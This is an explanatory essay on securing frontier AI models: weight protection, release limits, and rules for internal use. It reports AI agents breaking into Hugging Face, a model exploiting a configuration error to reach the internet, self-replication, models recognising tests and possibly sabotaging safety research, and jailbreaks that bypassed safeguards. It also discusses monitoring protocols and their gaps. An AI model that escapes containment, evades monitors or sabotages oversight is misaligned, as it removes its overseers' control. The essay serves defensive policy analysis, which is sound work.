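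A developer can promise SL3 in two ways. It can promise to carry out RAND's list of measures, which will protect less as attackers improve. Or it can promise to stop the attackers SL3 describes, adding measures as needed. Google DeepMind takes the second approach, adopting RAND's goals rather than its exact list. The second promise is better if offensive cyber capabilities arrive first, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because they have to judge whether the company would stop a syndicate it has never faced.

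Defenders can use the same models as attackers, a possibility Anthropic raised in 2025 when it set no threshold for cyber operations. Unlike most organisations, a developer can use its strongest model before anyone outside and concentrate on the few systems that touch its weights. Anthropic has since shown that AI can test some of its defences faster than people can. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attempts to get past its biology filters in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks to months. However, attacking the storage of weights is a different task from getting past filters.

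Nevo cites a rise in the share of companies using AI-powered security systems, from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. But Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need testing, approval and coordination before they can change an important system.

Older incidents support that concern. According to RAND, the SamSam ransomware attacks of 2015 to 2018 used flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. A break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had released a fix. Using AI to write fixes sooner doesn't ensure that people install them.

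Google DeepMind gives a different reason for its SL2+ recommendation on cyber offence, arguing that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft. This requires hospitals, utilities and small companies, as well as the developer, to improve their defences. The case for the developer using AI to protect its own weights is stronger, at least while it has better models than the thieves.

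If AI helps attackers more than defenders, security measures that depend on flawless software will lose their value first. Better models do not make it easier to hack past a guard or over a network connection that has been physically removed, although AI could help an attacker deceive the guard. A developer that expects offensive cyber capabilities to arrive first should therefore put more of its effort into physical barriers and hardware limits.

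### When the model moves its own weights

If autonomous replication comes first, the model itself may steal its weights. It already runs on the machines that hold them, and staff may have given it passwords and permission to change code. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. They say defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states, but their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. Google DeepMind likewise uses RAND's scale for this danger, though it acknowledges that RAND didn't design the scale for that purpose.

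A limit on how fast data can leave the machines is the clearest example of a measure that guards against both spies and a model trying to copy itself out. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte a second. Copying all the weights would take either of them about 23 days, yet the connection could still carry more than 150,000 words of text every second. If the limit were a tenth as high, copying the weights would take more than seven months.

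RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt ordinary work. The limits are harder to apply to a service with hundreds of millions of users than to a research team, because the service needs far more output. Training is harder still, because developers increasingly want to spread it over several sites. Under the draft SL5 standard, staff would have to carry any data above the limit between sites on encrypted drives, which the draft says may make such training infeasible.

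Several other measures work against both kinds of thief. A developer can allow machines that hold weights to run only code that staff have tested and signed, and can require two people to approve each critical operation. It can also keep central records of activity and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, which Anthropic hopes to do for its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. These measures can stop a model only if people keep the signing keys and approvals out of its reach. If the developer lets the model write and approve its own security software, requiring a second approval adds little.

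Background checks and protection for executives make it harder for a model to find a human helper, but they do nothing against the model directly. Isolating the systems where models do research also helps, but it affects how a company can use its own models.

### Ways round weight security

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, securing the remaining copies is pointless. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to publish even a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Other developers may also publish a model with the same capability. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that reproducing a demonstrated capability tends to become cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more groups can afford it. Weight security can therefore provide temporary protection, for a period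 that depends on how soon others match the capability.

A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The rival doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and an ordinary paid account may be enough to begin. The rival still needs a base model and computing power, and its copy may not match the original.

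RAND included distillation among the 38 attack routes it listed, though its experts were very unsure how well the AI-specific routes would work. At SL3, RAND recommends that developers limit the number of requests from one set of login credentials and watch for malicious requests. A rival could spread its requests over many accounts, so the developer also has to look for patterns across customers.

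Distillation matters most when a dangerous capability arrives in a model on sale. If the developer uses a research model only internally, outsiders can't collect its outputs without breaking in. A filter that blocks answers about weapons also keeps those answers out of a rival's training data. Filtering helps less with cyber offence, because a rival may gain much of the same skill by training on the model's ordinary programming answers.

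Thieves can also take the research methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method could save a rival with its own chips much of the research behind such gains. A researcher can explain a method in a conversation or a one-page note, so the transfer limit that makes copying terabytes take weeks would not prevent its theft.

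This weakness grows if research automation comes first, because the company would produce valuable methods faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that few people know all of it. But researchers make progress partly by sharing ideas, and strict divisions would slow them down.

### What to start before knowing the order

A developer can begin several parts of weight security before it knows which dangerous capability will arrive first. It should find every copy of its weights, move them to a few controlled machines and give fewer people and programs access. RAND treats this central control as a precondition for many later protections. These steps help against criminals, spies, careless staff and a model that tries to copy itself, and they require no new construction.

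Work on hardware and buildings must start early because both have long lead times. Chip makers need years to add security features, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a developer cannot influence a chip's design once it is complete. The same applies to the shielding and layout of a data centre. RAND normally advises finishing one security level before starting the next, but it makes an exception for a developer that may need several levels within a few years. Such a developer should begin the slowest parts of the higher levels while completing the lower ones.

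Staff vetting also belongs with this early work. A company can write a better access rule in a week, but may need new legal arrangements with the government before it can investigate staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency does.

Developers can delay the most disruptive security measures if they prepare for them early. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They could then avoid the lost productivity until a model needed the protection. But in the earlier example, with the pace of progress doubled, the two capabilities arrive only six months apart, so a developer would have to decide on the day the first one arrived to be ready for the second. If research automation comes first, it would be safer to decide based on a forecast.

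Of the measures for protecting weights, building SL5 facilities large enough for training depends most on which dangerous capability arrives first. The cost is easiest to justify for research automation or the most severe biological threats, and much harder to justify for a model that only gives amateurs modest help. Governments and developers could start with a small facility for running trained models. Nevo proposes such pilots to test the technology, train staff, and house a model in an emergency if it turns out after training to need much stronger protection.

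## Limits on who may use a released model

As long as a model's weights stay secure, its developer can decide what the service built on it will do and for whom. These release limits work best against bio uplift. They also help for a time against cyber offence, but they do little about research automation.

### How the layers work

The first layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. Users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusals, so developers train the model on those too. OpenAI also gave Astra a second, stricter setting that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

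The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

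OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a specially trained reasoning model that then decides whether to block the answer. Other classifiers monitor activity inside the model writing the answer, and can hold the answer back partway through for a second check.

Account checks look for patterns over time, because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack. OpenAI can respond by monitoring an account more closely, moving it to the stricter setting or banning it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. People can also split an attack among several accounts, which is harder to detect.

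Under vetted access, a developer loosens the limits for professionals whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers: Blue for common defensive work and Red for more specialised jobs such as staging practice attacks. Defenders build demonstration attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard access that ordinary customers get and 92% with Blue. Even with Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of hacking requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

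Many organisations have no staff who could use such a model, so OpenAI also gives access to security companies that work for them. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for testing, logs and human oversight. The customer gets the security company's help but no direct access to the model.

In a staged release, the developer first limits the model to vetted users, then opens it to the public once the filters are good enough.

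### Filters for biology

The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 combine classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and efforts to track new threats. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep the classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For a long time, the classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

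By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-funded groups as well as amateurs, and its models had become better at scientific work. Without special training, they beat dedicated protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Researchers need that skill to develop treatments, but others could misuse it. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

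Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers, including those for hacking, together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes many sessions unrelated to biology, so a biologist would trigger them far more often.

OpenAI has published a more direct comparison of missed threats and false alarms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half. But the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%.

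Because very few people want to build a biological weapon, safeguards with even a small false-alarm rate stop far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose Astra received 100,000 biology requests and ten came from a would-be attacker. At SecureBio's rates, the safeguards would stop about eight of those ten and about 4,700 legitimate requests.

OpenAI thinks an amateur would probably need repeated, tailored help with several stages of the work, so missing two requests in ten may matter less than it seems. Each further request gives the account checks another chance to detect misuse. This argument is weaker for an expert, who may need help with only one difficult step.

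### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic began its staged release on April 7, 2026, by giving Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology and security companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders of important software a head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries.

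Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, but it released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has the full set of filters, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and went only to vetted partners.

Anthropic took nine weeks to go from a restricted model to a public one of similar ability. It had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and it was extending classifiers it already had. Part of that groundwork came from the earlier effort on biology, so the release would probably have taken longer if cyber offence had been the first dangerous capability to arrive.

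Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

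Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The dispute showed that the label "jailbreak" is a poor guide to danger. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other models could do the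 same work, which supports it.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it first gave the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and organisations in Daybreak Blue were to get access next. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected the limits to block some legitimate defensive work.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate leaves open

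Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests covered biology.

| Requests in the jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

Sol's low biology safety scores result largely from how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Sol scored about 94% for safety on another set of severe biology requests, which included prompts from real use. The gap between Sol and Astra therefore doesn't reliably show how much safer Astra is in practice. Astra's score is more informative, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

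A real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since the model may refuse some requests however often someone asks, and a jailbreak that works once may work again. OpenAI ran a separate test in which the attacker could adapt, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

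The 8.5% figure covers only the model's trained refusals. An attacker who got past them would still face the classifiers and account checks, so the figure overstates how often a single attempt would defeat the whole system. It also doesn't distinguish an answer that any search engine could give from one that would help with a major attack.

Tests of the whole system were encouraging. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden work without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI itself found new ways to get the model's help with building attacks, and added defences against them. Such results can change quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied.

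### Why a head start is worth more in cybersecurity

A temporary limit on access to a model can bring lasting protection, because defenders with early access can use the same hacking skills as attackers to find and fix flaws first. Once a user installs the update, attackers can't exploit the flaw on that user's system, however good their models become.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the model and better techniques for directing models and filtering their reports.

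A fix can help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Defenders who find flaws faster also have to deliver fixes faster, or the published fixes can show attackers which flaws to target.

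A few months of early access would do little to protect the public from biological weapons, because developing a treatment or vaccine, testing it and producing enough of it takes far longer than updating a browser. But few people need knowledge that would help make such a weapon, so a developer can filter it strictly for years without getting in the way of most customers. A similar filter on hacking obstructs the whole security profession.

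Researchers who need sensitive biology can use vetted access. Anthropic planned to give selected life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology filters but with the hacking filters. By November 2026, it was offering its newest restricted model to both groups, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Separating the permissions prevents someone who steals a biologist's password from using the account for hacking.

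If the ability to help people make biological weapons arrives first, a developer should immediately set strict limits on who may use the model and expect to keep them. If cyber offence arrives first, the developer should give defenders access quickly, because their advantage will not last.

### What release limits cannot reach

Release limits cannot slow research automation inside the developer. If a developer stopped customers from using a model for AI research, its own research would continue as before. According to Anthropic's policy, internal tools are less restricted than products.

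Release limits offer some protection against replication, in which an agent working for a customer tries to copy itself elsewhere. In most of its services, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. But the monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor stops it. For some requests from other companies' software, OpenAI cannot link an agent's separate steps or pause it automatically. None of the safeguards applies once a copy is running on someone else's computer.

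Limits on who may use a model don't apply to models that anyone can download. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

### How soon open models catch up

Release limits on one company's model lose much of their force once an open model can do the same things. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this diffusion lag at four to seven months. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of the closed model released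 four months earlier.

In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Date of result | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

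The October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an undated forum post, found that the lag depended on the test, with four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. So open models may be further behind than the public scores suggest.

At the October rate, an open model would match Astra in March or April 2027, but that date is very uncertain. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. It also cautioned against applying its result to other capabilities, so these measurements can't be used to reliably estimate the lag for bio uplift.

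Research automation could lengthen the lag between the leading models and open ones. Suppose open models are six months behind when the leading developer doubles its pace, while open developers continue at the old one. After three months, the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the old pace. Open models reach the same point twelve months after the speedup began, so the lag has grown to nine months. But if open developers also use AI to speed up their research, or train their models on answers from the leader's models, the lag could stay the same or shrink.

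Price also affects how widely a capability spreads. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did worse at the task, but an attacker with many possible targets may prefer a cheaper model even if it fails more often.

Developers of open models can also stage a release, but only before they publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. Partners can find problems in two weeks, but most organisations need longer to fix them.

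### Using the time before they do

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If few defenders do so, the restriction mostly delays the danger.

It makes sense to give access first to the makers of widely used software, since one repair can protect millions of users. Small organisations need help as well as access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a programme that gives priority to defenders with few resources, such as water and electricity systems, local governments and community banks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that after attacks on American water systems, the company offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with technical help. They used this support to review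 code and settings and to develop and test repairs while the water kept running.

A six-month lag is long enough for a four-month repair project that starts within two months of the model's release. It isn't long enough to replace a utility's old control systems if that takes two years, and it helps little with developing new defences against disease. Such slow work has to begin before any model reaches the threshold, because release limits cannot delay the danger long enough to finish it.

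### The case for wider release

Cyber defenders have the strongest practical complaint about these limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Vetting helps defenders who apply and qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may not apply or qualify. Criminals can get around the limits by using an open model or a stolen account.

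Open models have also helped in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

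GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models when it helped Hugging Face, so the episode is a good argument for having capable open models but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous current model. A company can widen access to a restricted model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

Another objection is that restricted access lets a few companies decide who may do the most advanced security work. Glasswing's partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, while a small competitor without access has to defend its products with a weaker model. Restricted access also gives governments power. In June, a single American order led to users everywhere losing Fable 5, and selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back before Anthropic's other partners did. A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't risk losing access this way.

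Developers could answer part of this objection without publishing dangerous weights. They could set public criteria for vetted access, admit competitors and foreign defenders on equal terms, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. This would make access fairer, though developers and governments would still control it.

The objection is weakest for bio uplift, because few people lose anything important when a model won't help with weapons. It is much stronger for research automation. If a developer keeps a model that can automate research from customers but uses it freely itself, it gives up some sales but still gets the faster research, so the restriction may widen its lead over everyone else.

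## Rules for using models inside the company that built them

An AI company's staff usually start using a model before its customers can. They use it to write code, run experiments and build the next model, often with fewer restrictions than the public will have. A developer that checks for danger only before public release assumes that the model poses no danger until outsiders use it.

### What a check before release misses

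OpenAI's Preparedness Framework largely rests on this assumption. When a model reaches the High level for a capability, the company must have safeguards before it deploys the model. This requirement extends to development only at the Critical level, where it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. Cyber offence is a partial exception, as explained earlier.

The assumption mostly holds for bio uplift, because a company knows who its employees are and has far fewer employees than customers. Anthropic's biology thresholds therefore concern people who misuse its products or steal the model weights. Its threshold for research automation also concerns malicious employees.

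Release checks address only part of the risk from cyber offence. Most criminals are outside the company, but a model with strong hacking skills can also do damage during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that drove most of that intrusion, so no release check would have applied to it.

If research automation comes first, the danger begins with ordinary work by the company's staff. If replication comes first, a model could escape from a training run or an internal project. In either case, a check before release could come months too late. Internal models can also be much stronger than the ones a company sells. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic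 mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the rules contain

A full set of rules for internal use has six parts:

- **Assessment:** the company tests a model before staff may use it in their ordinary work.
- **Access limits:** the company decides which files, passwords, tools and networks the model can reach, and which staff can use it.
- **Isolation:** staff run risky work, such as hacking tests, on machines cut off from the internet and from other company systems.
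- **Records and monitoring:** the company logs what models and staff do, and looks for trouble while the work is still running.
- **Human approval:** people make the key research decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.
- **Reports to outsiders:** the company tells a government, an auditor or the public about the risks of models that no customer has used.

Clymer and colleagues proposed similar rules in 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Contributors included researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities and from Western safety groups, which suggests that such rules could find support in both China and the West.

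A developer reaches the lower of the proposal's two thresholds when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code the agents write by themselves, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. Staff opinion is weak evidence on its own, an objection METR also raised to Anthropic's staff survey.

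By the time a developer reaches this threshold, its staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models. The main worry is that a misaligned model could sabotage this work by putting harmful material into training data, falsifying a safety experiment or failing to report another model's misbehaviour. Developers should therefore inspect training data and review the code that agents write for experiments. They should also be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power for unauthorised work, such as a training run, and have a plan to shut them down.

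The higher threshold concerns agents that could improve rapidly, perhaps within a year, until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from at most a few people with ordinary technical skills. By the time its agents reach this threshold, a developer should be promptly telling its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only staff use. It should also be able to stop people and models from stealing its software. Clymer and colleagues call such rapid improvement speculative and say it may never happen.

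The proposal describes well what a company needs if research automation comes first. It is less suited to cyber offence, because a model can break out of a test long before agents do half of a company's research. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer could endorse all four recommendations without committing to act on a particular date.

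### OpenAI's changes after July

Nobody was monitoring the research model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That approach fails when the company underestimates a model, which is also when it most needs the monitoring.

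Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules after its first warning about Astra in August. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold on August 18. Safety research was due to move first to the new, more secure systems.

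The new rules require stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that a break-in at one point should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

Monitoring now works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

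OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power used to run the models. A team that had 120 units of compute and used it all on monitored work would get 100 units of work and use 20 on monitoring, so it would do a sixth less work. If only half of its compute went to monitored work, it would do a twelfth less. A company whose research has sped up can bear these losses. Even if progress slowed by the full sixth, a developer that had doubled its pace would still be moving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

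OpenAI described a broader system on November 18. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines | Isolation and monitoring |
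| Internal use | Staff's ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Products for people and organisations | Alignment training, filters and later investigation |

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. OpenAI doesn't yet trust this training alone to prevent harm during research, when models haven't finished their safety training. Research can also involve so many agents that nobody can watch each action they take. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

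The research rules had an early test on September 20, when a model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the August rule for critical boundaries applied, they should have stopped it about two hours sooner. Such a delay could be serious if self-replication is the first dangerous capability to arrive, because the small model in the self-copying experiment needed only slightly longer to spread across four countries.

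Deciding to stop a model was the slow step. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all research work in which a model is running and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The models also stop if the system itself fails. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was also pausing work automatically, without anyone having to decide, when a research model reached the internet.

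An automatic stop of this kind can't be used once the model moves to internal use, because staff then work with it on systems connected to the internet. The model can also reach OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move a major change in risk. Before allowing internal use, the company tests whether the model gets round security restrictions and how well monitors detect unsafe behaviour. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave.

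These tests are very important because the model gains access to sensitive systems just as OpenAI removes the isolation. A model may recognise that it is being tested, so OpenAI also keeps monitoring all use of its leading models at this stage, particularly for attempts to send data outside the company.

OpenAI now does more than its written commitments require. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a rating that requires only security controls under version 2 of the framework. The model is also Critical for cyber offence, so OpenAI must protect its development anyway. The framework's gap for research automation therefore doesn't affect this model.

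### Anthropic's plan to record everything

Anthropic's policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state. The company would collect logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

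Complete records are useful whichever capability comes first, because investigators can use them to answer questions nobody thought to ask at the time, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its July incident. But records don't stop anything by themselves, and Anthropic would rely on AI to read most of the logs. If that AI shares the faults of the model it is checking, it may miss them.

Anthropic's target date of January 1, 2027 falls more than seven weeks after it announced that it had met its research automation threshold, and the date is a public goal rather than a firm commitment. An early, forecast-based trigger should prevent this kind of gap, but the trigger came too late for a safeguard that was still being built.

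Anthropic has a firmer duty to report on internal models. Its regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which provides a check on executives' decisions beyond the public version. However, staff can already be using the model when the report appears. If progress is twice as fast as normal, even the 30-day deadline for analysing a much riskier internal model allows two months' worth of normal progress before the analysis is due.

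Anthropic recommends that the whole industry go further. It thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer will probably need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers from getting round it. Most security programmes guard against staff who exceed their authority, but this policy would also guard against misuse by the people who hold that authority, because a few of them could direct a very large number of AIs doing research.

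### Which decisions people should keep

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues support the idea but note that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

People cannot approve every change that AI agents make inside a company. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day to the company's code and experiments, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 800 hours a day, the full-time work of over 100 people. Those people would probably start approving changes without reading them.

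For routine work at OpenAI, an automatic reviewer checks what the company's programming agents do and refers risky actions back to the employee in charge. People could then concentrate on a few decisions that are hard to undo: starting a large training run, giving a model access to a new system, changing the software that monitors it, and moving it from isolated research to ordinary use. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages cover the last of these. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

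The people who approve a decision also need evidence they can check. Anthropic expects AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could be capable of manipulating the results. It recommends that analysts in that case treat key evidence as possibly unreliable. For a large training run, people might rerun a few of the most important safety experiments themselves, which would take time that a company in a race is reluctant to spend.

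Human approval matters most if research automation comes first, but that is also when it slows work the most. A company gains little from automated research if people hold up each step. If it required approval only for a short list of decisions where a mistake would be hardest to reverse, it could keep most of the speed and still have a person responsible for those decisions.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

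Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be released safely, according to Mills, who cites more than two dozen sources. Some want the companies to keep future leading models for internal use and offer the public narrower products in fields such as science and mathematics. Others think the companies should stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are among staff.

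Keeping a model inside the company prevents much misuse. Outsiders can't jailbreak it, use a stolen customer account to get its help, or train their own model on its answers. If the first dangerous capability is helping people make biological weapons, keeping the model internal removes most of the danger as long as the weights are secure. The company also avoids the trade-off between blocking attackers and blocking legitimate biologists, but only because it denies the model to both groups.

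An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models. It added that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

The evidence from 2026 supports Anthropic's reply. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal. Mills' sources also say that the newest models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If that is right, a ban on release would not solve the most immediate problem.

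Such a ban could make matters worse if research automation comes first. The company would keep the whole benefit of faster research while fewer outsiders examined the model. OpenAI publishes a system card with its test results when it releases a leading model, and has outside groups test the most capable ones. A model that is never released could miss both unless the company extends them to internal use. OpenAI has taken one step in this direction. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess OpenAI's safeguards from within the company.

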